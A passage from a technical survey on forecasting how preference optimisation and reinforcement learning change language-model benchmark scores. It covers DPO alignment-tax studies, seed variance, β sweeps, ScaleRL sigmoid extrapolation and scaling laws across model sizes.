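| AIME 2025 | 66.2 → 70.7 | +4.5 | +5.1 | 72.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 → 74.5 | +4.0 | +2.7 | 76.0 |
| PopQA | 33.1 → 37.0 | +3.9 | +3.9 | 31.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 → 76.0 | +2.5 | +5.0 | 76.8 |
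| OMEGA | 43.1 → 45.2 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 50.6 |
| AGI Eval | 85.9 → 87.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 | 88.2 |
| GPQA | 55.7 → 57.6 | +1.9 | +2.8 | 58.1 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 90.0 → 91.6 | +1.6 | +3.2 | 91.4 |
| MBPP+ | 66.7 → 67.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | 68.0 |
| Safety | 64.8 → 65.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | 68.8 |
| MATH | 95.6 → 95.9 | +0.3 | −2.0 | 96.1 |
| BigBenchHard | 88.8 → 89.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 89.8 |
| MMLU | 85.3 → 85.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 85.4 |
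| IFBench | 37.0 → 34.4 | −2.6 | −1.7 | 47.6 |
| IFEval | 83.9 → 80.6 | −3.3 | −2.0 | 89.0 |

DPO mostly helped, especially in chat (AlpacaEval), programming and competition mathematics. The clearest losses at both sizes were on IFEval and IFBench, which check whether a response obeys explicit instructions about its form. About 23,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs came from prompts with such instructions, so including a skill in the preference data did not prevent it from declining. The preferred responses came from a stronger model than the rejected ones, and the two may have differed mostly in ways unrelated to obeying the instruction.

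The changes at the two sizes are very similar, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.91 across the 17 benchmarks. Using each 7B change as the forecast for 32B would have given an average error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.7 for a forecast of no change. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a trial of the same recipe on a smaller model predicts capability losses better than results from another laboratory's model of the target size.

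Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Repeated evaluations of one model on IFEval have a standard deviation of 0.88 points, so the difference between two single evaluations has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.88, or 1.2 points. A fall of 3.3 points is much larger than that. On GPQA, the corresponding standard deviation is 2.1 points, so the 32B model's gain of 1.9 could easily be chance. These figures don't include the variation from repeating DPO, because the table shows only one finished model at each size. Ettinger and colleagues also tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and used the evaluation suite to pick the best candidates, so a team running an untested recipe once would probably get somewhat worse results.

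Later stages can reverse the losses and gains from DPO. RL, which included about 30,000 instruction-following prompts, raised the 32B model's IFEval score to 89.0, well above its level before DPO. It also removed the whole gain on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. After the extended RL run described earlier, the AlpacaEval score was back at 69.1, its value before DPO. A forecast for the DPO stage can therefore be wrong about whether the released model's score rises or falls.

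### A pre-registered test with eight seeds

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, repeated the same DPO run on Qwen3.5-4B eight times with different random seeds to see how much the alignment tax varies. Yuan pre-registered the predictions and the rules for judging them before most of the runs.

The runs used LoRA and a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length. With h as defined for DPO earlier and |y| as the number of tokens in a response, the preference margin is

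m = 0.5 · (h(y⁺)/|y⁺| − h(y⁻)/|y⁻|)

The loss is −log σ(m) minus half the average log-probability per token of the preferred response. The second term keeps the probability of the preferred responses from falling during training.

The preference data had 647 pairs about company filings. From 447 of them, the model learned to prefer a long analysis to a shortened version without the figures and dates. From the other 200, it learned to prefer calling the right software tool to calling the wrong one. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In extraction, the model copies three fields from a filing into a structured record. In tool calling, it writes a command in JSON, a standard data format. In routing, it assigns a request to one of five categories by writing a short label.

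A study that finds no significant loss may have too little data to detect one. Yuan therefore required positive evidence that any change was under 5 points. The 90% confidence interval for the change had to lie within ±5 points, whether computed across seeds or across questions, and at least seven of the eight seeds had to show a change within that range.

| Task | In the preference data? | Before → after DPO | Change | Range over eight seeds |
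|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No | 97.5 → 97.0 | −0.6 | −3.8 to +2.5 |
| Tool calling | Yes | 98.8 → 95.2 | −3.5 | −6.3 to −1.9 |
| Routing | No | 93.8 → 63.6 | −30.2 | −45.0 to −16.9 |

The main prediction, that all three tasks would stay within 5 points, failed. Only extraction met the standard. Tool calling narrowly missed it because its interval across questions reached −5.3, and routing missed it by much more. Routing lost the most on every seed, and extraction lost less than tool calling on six of the eight. Yuan also expected the margin on held-out style pairs to exceed the margin on tool-calling pairs at all four checkpoints tested, but it did so at only two when measured with the compressed 4-bit parameters used in training, and at none with the 16-bit base model.

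Yuan suggests that routing suffered because a bare label is the output least like the long answers the model learned to prefer. This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Extraction also needs short structured output and had no preference pairs, yet the model kept that ability. At least half of the extraction questions shared a company and filing section with the preference data, which may have helped.

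For a forecaster, the spread matters as much as the average. The routing changes have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so a 95% prediction interval for one more run of the same recipe is

−30.2 ± 2.36 × 8.2 × √(1 + 1/8), or about −51 to −10

The 2.36 is the t-distribution value for eight runs. Even with eight completed runs, a forecaster could predict little more than that the ninth will lose a lot.

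Testing only the finished model would also have missed much of what happened during training. The table shows the average routing result over that period, with the margin measured during the runs.

| Point in training | Accuracy | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Margin about 1 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| Margin about 3 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
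| Margin about 5 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| End (step 180) | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in the first 20 steps. At a margin of around 3, the model began producing plausible labels that did not exist, such as one built from the words "total revenues". It later produced fewer of these, which raised accuracy slightly even though the share of valid but wrong labels kept growing. Linear extrapolation from the first two checkpoints would have missed the collapse, and extrapolation from the next two would have predicted a much larger recovery than occurred.

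The apparent collapse in extraction at the same point, to 61.6% on average, came from exact-match scoring. The model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and a scorer that accepted both gave 98.8%.

The margin was little help in predicting which task would suffer. More than 96% of it came from making the rejected responses less likely. The preferred responses stayed about as likely as before, but routing still deteriorated. The log-probability of the correct answers was more informative. Measured with the 16-bit base model, it fell by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calling and 1.47 on routing. This ranks the tasks correctly by loss, but routing's loss was almost nine times that of tool calling, a much larger difference than the log-probabilities suggest.

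The study tested only one small model, using synthetic preferences and adapters on just 0.034% of its parameters. Every run included the term that protects preferred responses, so the results can't show whether it helped. Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the eight seeds, and no outside party can confirm the dates of the pre-registration. Leaving out those two seeds changes the routing loss only slightly, to 32.5 points.

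### Changing DPO's strength

A developer who has tested two values of DPO's β may want to estimate the effect of a value between them. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tried 13 values on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, starting each run from the same base model. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow preferences. This is the reverse of the usual definition, in which β is the strength of the KL penalty (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), so it is safer to rely on the β values than on Pollanen's description of them.

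The capability scores compare the log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. A positive score means the model assigns a higher log-probability per token to the right ones. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B.

| β | Logic score | Final preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 5.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
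| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 |

Interpolating along the nearly flat line between the scores at 0.004 and 0.050 would have given a forecast of about −0.38 at 0.012, but the measured score was +0.15.

Pollanen describes the rise and fall as a phase transition, but the data are too noisy to locate sharp changes. Five seeds at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13 on logic, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the difference between two single runs. The drop of 0.22 between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009 could therefore easily be chance. The broad hump, from about −0.4 at both ends to around zero in the middle, is harder to dismiss. But the logic score comes from only three questions, and at β = 0.010 one was positive and two were negative.

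By contrast, Qwen's scores changed smoothly, which would make interpolation reasonable, and LLaMA-2's logic score stayed nearly flat. The small changes in LLaMA-2's score were negatively correlated with the preference margin (−0.91). A developer who chose the β with the highest margin would have picked one of the worst settings for logic, but the score would have been only slightly lower than at the best setting.

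Pollanen also reports that a period of training at a higher β does lasting damage. Across five seeds, models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29 on logic, while models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, which could have caused the loss alone. Runs of 400 steps at 0.01 would have shown whether it did.

Developers who interpolate between two values of β therefore need to check the interpolated result on their own model. A single run at the midpoint can reveal a large deviation, but distinguishing a smaller one from noise takes several seeds at each setting.

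### Testing for losses before and during training

The number of seeds to run depends on how much results vary between seeds. For n runs with standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is ±t · s/√n, where t depends on n. The table uses the standard deviations from Yuan's tool-calling and routing results.

| Seeds | Stable task (s = 1.6) | Unstable task (s = 8.2) |
|---|---|---|
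| 3 | ±3.9 points | ±20.4 points |
| 5 | ±1.9 points | ±10.2 points |
| 8 | ±1.3 points | ±6.9 points |

Three seeds are enough to reveal that a task is unstable, but not to measure its loss. A developer can put these figures to use as follows:

1. Choose the tests before training. Include tasks the preference data covers, tasks it doesn't cover, and outputs that look very different from the preferred responses, such as short labels, tool calls and strict formats. Add reading comprehension and translation, where InstructGPT lost most, along with knowledge, mathematics and code.
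2. Score the model just before preference optimisation, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Use both an exact scorer and one that accepts equivalent answers.
3. Write down the largest acceptable loss on each task, and require the confidence interval to exclude anything worse.
4. Run the full recipe on a smaller model from the same family, with three seeds at first and eight for any task whose results vary widely or fall near the limit. Use the change on each task as the forecast for the larger model.
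5. At the target size, save checkpoints from the first few dozen steps onwards and run the tests on each. Investigate if invalid outputs appear, if correct answers become much less likely, or if the exact scorer falls and the tolerant one doesn't. A rising preference margin is not evidence that capabilities are safe. Margins also depend on numerical precision: in Yuan's runs, the same adapters had a margin of about 7 with 4-bit parameters and about 3 with 16-bit ones.
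6. If a task falls below its limit, try an earlier checkpoint or mix in pre-training data, then repeat all the tests, since the remedy may reduce some of the gains.
7. Test again after any later RL, and base the forecast for the released model on those scores.

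## Extrapolating a reinforcement-learning run from its early part

RL with verifiable rewards has no learned reward model for the language model to exploit. In a stable run, the share of correct answers climbs quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually seems to level off. Such runs can take weeks, and a developer partway through one needs to know how much more the model would improve if the run continued.

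### The ScaleRL procedure

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, present a way to forecast this, along with a training recipe called ScaleRL. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems after a round of SFT. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Hold out some of the training prompts. The team set aside 1,000 random problems from a set of about 53,000 and trained on the rest.
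2. Record the pass rate as training proceeds. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. With 16,000 answers, sampling noise has a standard error of at most 0.4 points.
3. Discard the earliest part. The team dropped roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, when the pass rate rises fast and almost in a straight line.
4. Fit a sigmoid to the remaining points.
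5. Extend the curve to the planned compute, and check it against new measurements if training continues.

The curve is the saturating sigmoid introduced earlier, with new names for its constants:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL starts. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain. The exponent B sets how sharply the curve rises around the midpoint. At four times the midpoint compute, a run with B = 1 has made 80% of its gain and a run with B = 2 has made 94%. All of these constants are specific to one combination of model, recipe and training data.

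Fitting the three unknown constants together is unstable, so the team tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 midpoints. They found the best exponent for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. This search can't return a ceiling above 0.80, so anyone reusing it should widen the range. A best fit at the edge of the range is a sign that the data don't determine the ceiling.

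Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues use 0.02 as their margin of error.

### How much the long runs had left to gain

For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The new measurements closely followed the extrapolated curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645.

This test is easier than the number of hours suggests. Under the published constants for this run (a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. A forecaster who predicted no improvement after 50,000 hours would have been wrong by at most 3 points.

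The other tests also began forecasting after most of the gain had been made. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 hours of their 16,000-hour runs, by which time the standard ScaleRL run had made 90% of its gain. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, for 45,000 hours and fitted the curve to the first 16,000, by which time that run had made about 90% of its gain. The results are good evidence that a sigmoid can predict the last tenth of a gain, but they provide little evidence about forecasts made halfway up the curve, which would save far more compute.

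The long run shows that the choice of formula matters. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, so the power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

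### Changes that raise the ceiling and changes that add speed

A recipe that improves faster at first can level off lower, as the fitted constants for several of the larger runs show.

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch size 768, responses up to 14k tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Responses up to 32k tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
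| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics and code together, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Suppose the 8B model starts at 0.30. With these constants, the smaller batch would reach 60% after 16,000 GPU-hours and the larger one 53%. The larger batch would not overtake the smaller one until about 38,000 hours. A developer who compared raw scores at 16,000 hours would pick the smaller batch, even though the larger one would score higher in a 100,000-hour run.

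Before assembling ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues changed one part of a baseline recipe at a time. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling substantially. One was replacing the baseline loss, from a method called DAPO, with a loss called CISPO. The DAPO loss drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction training is pushing it. CISPO limits the token's weight instead, so the model keeps learning from it.

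Numerical precision also affected the ceiling. Some GPUs generate responses while others update the model, and the two groups run software that computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. The loss depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches disturb training. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

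Other changes mostly affected speed. These included how the loss averages over tokens and responses, how it scales rewards within a batch, and whether the developer penalises long responses or cuts them off. The paper's abstract says that the schedule for passing updated parameters to the GPUs that generate responses also mainly affects speed, but an appendix says that it moves the ceiling too.

The team then removed the parts of ScaleRL one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all fell within the 0.02 margin, even without the precision fix. Khatri and colleagues think the fix mainly helps losses like DAPO's, which are more sensitive to numerical errors, and they found that it still helped with Llama 4 Scout. The original 0.52 may also have been a poor estimate. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours, so the fit had to determine three constants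 from the roughly 13 tests after the discarded part. Either way, a forecaster can't add 0.09 to another recipe's ceiling just because that recipe includes the fix.

The effect of the number of responses per problem also depends on the setup. Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch size fixed, and the curves barely changed. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead kept the number of problems fixed and tried 8 to 2,048 responses for each. Runs with few responses per problem improved quickly and levelled off early, while those with more kept improving for longer. On the easier of their two problem sets, using more than 512 responses brought no further benefit. A ceiling measured with few responses per problem may therefore be too low for a run with many.

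### Runs that break down

A sigmoid that rises towards a ceiling can't predict that training will collapse. When Khatri and colleagues trained their 8B model with a recipe based on DeepSeek's, it became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The usual warning was a growing share of responses that hit the length limit. At a batch size of 768, runs typically became unstable once that share reached 10–15%, and their performance didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs with the 8B model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. A forecaster can track this share alongside the pass rate and distrust the curve if the share rises.

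The settings that keep a run stable depend on how hard the problems are. Cheng, Xie and colleagues used one set of problems that the starting model solved in 30–60% of attempts and another that it solved in at most about 6%. On the easier set, a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stopped the model from settling too early on a few responses, but on the harder set they made training unstable. Changing the problems partway through a run can therefore invalidate the fit even if the rest of the recipe is unchanged.

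Leaving unstable runs out of an analysis makes an extrapolation method look more reliable than it is, because the developer doesn't know in advance which runs will fail. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes fitting sigmoids to the early measurements of each stable run (the first 71%, on average) and checking them on the rest. For runs that no sigmoid would fit, it uses the best score before the collapse as the ceiling, which is a sensible way to describe a finished run but doesn't help forecast one still in progress.

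### A line and two sigmoids

An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.30 and follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 0.455 at 4,000 hours and 0.548 at 16,000. The table compares this true curve with a simpler forecast, a log-linear line through those two points, which rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. It also shows a second sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.80, an exponent of 0.81 and a midpoint of 10,800 hours.

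| GPU-hours | True curve, ceiling 0.61 | Log-linear line | Sigmoid with ceiling 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 38.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| 2,500 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| 4,000 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 8,000 | 50.7% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| 16,000 | 54.8% | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| 50,000 | 58.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.8% | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Between 4,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, the line stays within about half a point of the true curve. By 100,000 hours it is 7 points too high and well above the ceiling. At $2 per GPU-hour, continuing from 16,000 to 100,000 hours would cost $168,000. The line predicts a 12-point gain from that spending, but the actual gain would be 5 points.

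The line fits so well because a sigmoid is nearly straight in the middle when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Between 30% and 70% of a run's total gain, the curve's slope stays within 16% of its steepest value. The curve flattens enough to reveal a ceiling and its approximate height only after that.

Even a developer who knows that the true curve is a sigmoid may not be able to tell from early measurements where it will level off. The two sigmoids in the table stay within about 0.2 points of each other up to 4,000 hours, which could be less than the noise in a single test, but they differ by 13 points at 100,000 hours. A developer who stopped measuring at 4,000 hours could fit either curve, and the fitting software would report one ceiling as if the data had determined it.

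The choice becomes much easier with measurements up to 16,000 hours, when the run has made 80% of its gain. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.80 that passes through the true values at 1,500 and 16,000 hours would be about 1.6 points too low at 5,000 hours. That error is several times the sampling noise, and nearby tests would show it too.

The same difficulty occurs in pre-training, where the lowest achievable loss corresponds to the ceiling. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 small training runs each. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the lowest achievable loss varied widely. The paper concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

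One option is to fit a curve that has no ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Most of their RL runs ended before levelling off, so they fitted a log-linear line to each run and used the lines in a law that links pre-training to RL. A line has only two constants to estimate, which makes it reasonable for short forecasts, but it will eventually overestimate performance because it never levels off.

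### Two runs that followed different curves

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the line and the sigmoid on benchmarks from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run, and on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

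Over the first 200 steps, the line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable, and both explained more than 99% of the variation in the average score on five benchmarks. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line. The run with added code flattened out and stayed closer to the sigmoid on the average score, the planning test ACPBench and the mathematics tests, where the line's predictions were increasingly too high.

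The line and the sigmoid could give very different forecasts. For the run with added code, the line predicted a gain of 6.6 points on AIME 2024 with every doubling of compute, but the sigmoid's ceiling was 46.6%, and the model had already scored 46.2% at step 200. A good fit up to that step was no reason to prefer either forecast.

The table gives the sigmoid's ceilings for both runs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the ceiling with compute measured in GPU-hours, and the second is the ceiling with compute measured in training steps.

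| Benchmark | Mathematics run, score at step 200 | Fitted ceilings | Mathematics and code run, score at step 200 | Fitted ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.4 | 100 / 100 | 88.3 | 90.4 / 90.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 / 37.9 | 46.2 | 46.6 / 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.2 | 26.2 / 25.9 | 31.4 | 35.8 / 36.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100 / 100 | 36.7 | 48.5 / 38.0 |
| ACPBench | 66.1 | 69.3 / 72.3 | 72.1 | 76.2 / 74.0 |

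The ceilings of 100 are just the highest value the fit allowed. For LiveCodeBench in the mathematics run, the fit in GPU-hours put the midpoint at more than a million hours, though the data covered only a few thousand. In the run with added code, changing the unit of compute moved the LiveCodeBench ceiling from 48.5% to 38.0%. Both fits used the same scores, but under the first the model still has 12 points to gain, while under the second it has almost stopped improving. On AIME 2024, one of the ceilings is below a score the model had already reached.

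Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn that their fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits. A developer can run the same check without extra training by fitting the curve once against GPU-hours and once against steps. If the two ceilings differ, the data from the run haven't determined its ceiling. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, since both fits for the mathematics run on MATH-500 hit the same artificial limit.

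The paper also offers a theory of why both curves fit. In this theory, the language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL makes valid strategies more likely. If training raises the probability of a valid strategy from a to b, both the line and the sigmoid can match the score with an error of order (b − a)², so halving the interval cuts the error to about a quarter. The main text puts the error bounds below 1% for intervals of up to 30 points, but in an appendix example that runs from 65% to 95%, the bounds are 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line. The proof assumes a single training problem. The theory helps explain why short stretches of a run look so regular, but it doesn't support extending either curve far beyond them.

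### Held-out problems and new domains

ScaleRL forecasts performance on held-out problems drawn at random from the same set as the training problems. RL directly increases the pass rate on such problems, so progress on them tends to be smooth. The held-out set is also large, which makes its scores less noisy. AIME has only 30 problems, and with 32 answers to each, its standard error can reach 1.6 points, four times the maximum for ScaleRL's held-out set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the average score over five benchmarks changed more smoothly than some of the individual scores. Their extrapolations were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning.

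In a new domain, the result also depends on whether the habits that training rewards are useful there. By step 200, the mathematics run had raised the ACPBench score from 54.3% to 66.1%, but it had lowered the score on ToolUse, a test of calling software tools, from 30.9% to 22.7%, and on IFEval from 66.2% to 59.6%. In one ToolUse example, the base model made the single correct call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then invented further interaction and repeated it, which the scorer marked as wrong. A curve fitted to held-out mathematics problems would show only steady improvement.

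Khatri and colleagues report that, even within mathematics, their runs with smaller batches stagnated early on separate benchmarks while the held-out pass rate was still improving. This did not happen with larger batches. Held-out and benchmark performance were correlated across their runs, but they leave a full study of how well one predicts the other to future work.

The choice of score can matter as much as the domain. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games, without using language models. The agents' average game score extrapolated poorly. The researchers also calculated an Elo rating from how often each agent outscored the others. This rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and gave good forecasts at much larger scales. However, in one game the trend in the best model size reversed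 for a stretch, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

A developer who needs a forecast for coding or tool use has to test those skills at intervals during training, using enough questions, and enough answers per question, to keep the noise small. Fitting a line and a sigmoid to each test's scores gives a rough range for the final score. If some scores in that range would justify continuing the run and others would not, the developer can train a little further and fit again, because the line and the sigmoid diverge as scores approach their ceiling.

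## Forecasting reinforcement-learning gains across model sizes and checkpoints

The ScaleRL sigmoid needs measurements from the run it describes, so it can't help a developer who has not yet chosen a model to train. That developer needs a forecast based on properties of the starting model, such as its size, its pre-training loss or how often it already solves the problems.

### A law that links pre-training to RL in chess

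Shen and colleagues, whose chess models were described in the last section, designed their study to answer this question. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations, in chess moves instead of words, before choosing one. In the RL stage, a model received a reward only if it got every move of a puzzle right. By using chess, the team could vary the amount of pre-training freely and check every move exactly. They ran RL from 36 checkpoints at four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters).

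After fitting a log-linear line to each run, as described earlier, they looked for formulas that would predict the line's height and slope from pre-training alone:

- R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)
- f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85 · L)
- g(N, T) = a + b · log₁₀ T + c · log₁₀ N

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, C is RL compute in FLOP, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pre-training tokens. The function f gives the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g gives the change in score for each tenfold change in RL compute. After 10²⁰ FLOP, models with pre-training losses of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 should score about 14%, 24% and 43%, respectively. The fitted value of b is about 0.017, so ten times as many pre-training tokens would add about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The coefficient for model size,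 c, is positive but smaller.

Pre-training loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.99 with the runs' fitted scores at 10²⁰ FLOP and −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. However, the smallest models' runs ended well below 10²⁰ FLOP, so their scores there are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The slope was harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pre-training tokens.

To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out some runs, refitted the formulas to the rest and predicted the missing scores. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

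| Runs left out | What the forecaster knows | Error, points |
|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Measured pre-training loss | 1.0 |
| One run at a time | Only model size and tokens | 1.9 |
| All runs of one size, averaged over the four sizes | Only model size and tokens | 2.4 |
| All runs of the 680M model | Only model size and tokens | 4.8 |

The last row is the best guide for a developer planning a larger model, because it is the only test that extrapolates to a larger size. Its error is twice the average, even though the 680-million-parameter model is only 3.4 times the size of the next largest.

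The law also predicts the height of a learning curve better than its shape. Forecasts based only on model size and tokens had a median within-run R² of −0.86, so for most runs a flat line at the run's own average score would have fitted better. That line is not a competing forecast, because nobody knows a run's average score in advance. Shen and colleagues note that some runs barely improved, which makes R² unstable, and that the errors in points were small. But a developer who wants to know how much another month of RL would add needs the slope, which the law predicts less well.

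The slope formula failed on the easiest puzzles, where the stronger models soon ran out of problems to improve on and their slopes fell. Only the 20M models trained long enough for the team to fit sigmoids. The fitted ceilings of those ten runs ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pre-training loss generally had higher ceilings.

The team also used the law to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50M model to 28% for a 680M model. Scores changed little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

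A check outside chess used a one-billion-parameter language model pre-trained mostly on mathematical text. Fourteen checkpoints, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens, each received the same SFT and RL. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pre-training improved faster. Because this was a single pre-training run at one size, it can't separate the effect of loss from that of tokens, or test the size term. It also stopped at 200 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 2,500 at which catastrophic overtraining began in OLMo-1B, so it doesn't show that more pre-training keeps helping RL indefinitely.

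### Model size and the Qwen2.5 experiments

Most developers choose between finished models of different sizes and can't vary the pre-training behind them. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied one RL recipe to seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using both base and instruction-tuned versions. They trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and tested on 500 held-out problems from the same source. Their law describes the error rate, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

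- log(error) = −k(N) · log C + E(N)
- k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

On logarithmic axes, the error falls along a straight line with slope k, which the paper calls learning efficiency. k increases with model size but can't exceed a limit, K, and it reaches half of K at a model size of N₀. For the base models up to 32B, the fit gives K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. The table shows what these constants imply.

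| Model size | k | Reduction in error rate from ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% |
| 14B | 0.068 | 14% |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72B | 0.122 | 25% |
| No limit on size | 0.152 | 30% |

Tan and colleagues forecast the 72B model's slope from a fit to models up to 32B, and report that the forecast closely matched the actual run. Their published constants support this. A separate fit to the early training steps of all the models, including the 72B one, implies a slope of 0.114 for the 72B base model, against a forecast of 0.122. For a model that starts with an error rate of 50%, the error rates predicted by these two slopes differ by only 0.7 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. For the instruction-tuned 72B model, the two slopes agree to within 1%.

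But the paper gives no formula for E(N), which sets the height of each line. Results from the smaller models can therefore predict how fast the 72B model will improve but not what it will score, and a forecaster would have to start training it to find its line's height. The reported R² values above 0.99 are also less impressive because each model's height is fitted separately, and the heights alone account for much of the difference between a model that fails 94% of the problems and one that fails 44%.

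Extrapolating from the two smaller models underestimates the final error rate at 72B by more than 5 percentage points. The base models with 14 and 32 billion parameters finished with error rates of 60.5% and 49.4%. A straight line through these points, against the logarithm of size, predicts 38.4% at 72B, but the actual rate was 43.6%. The same calculation for the instruction-tuned models predicts 35.9%, but the actual rate was 43.2%. Both errors are much larger than the standard deviation between repeats of the 72B runs, which was about 1.4 points.

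Adding the two largest models also changed one of the study's conclusions. In an earlier version that stopped at 14B, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the larger model always did better for the same RL compute, with no trade-off between size and length of training, though they suspected the pattern might not last. In the later version, the 32B model is ahead of the 72B model at first, because a smaller model can take more training steps for the same compute. A developer with a small RL budget who relied on the earlier result would have chosen the 72B model when the 32B model would have done better.

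A law of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but with a much lower K (0.074, compared with 0.144 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models), so forecasters have to refit the constants for each model family. The law covers only problems like those in training. RL on mathematics barely changed scores in code and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

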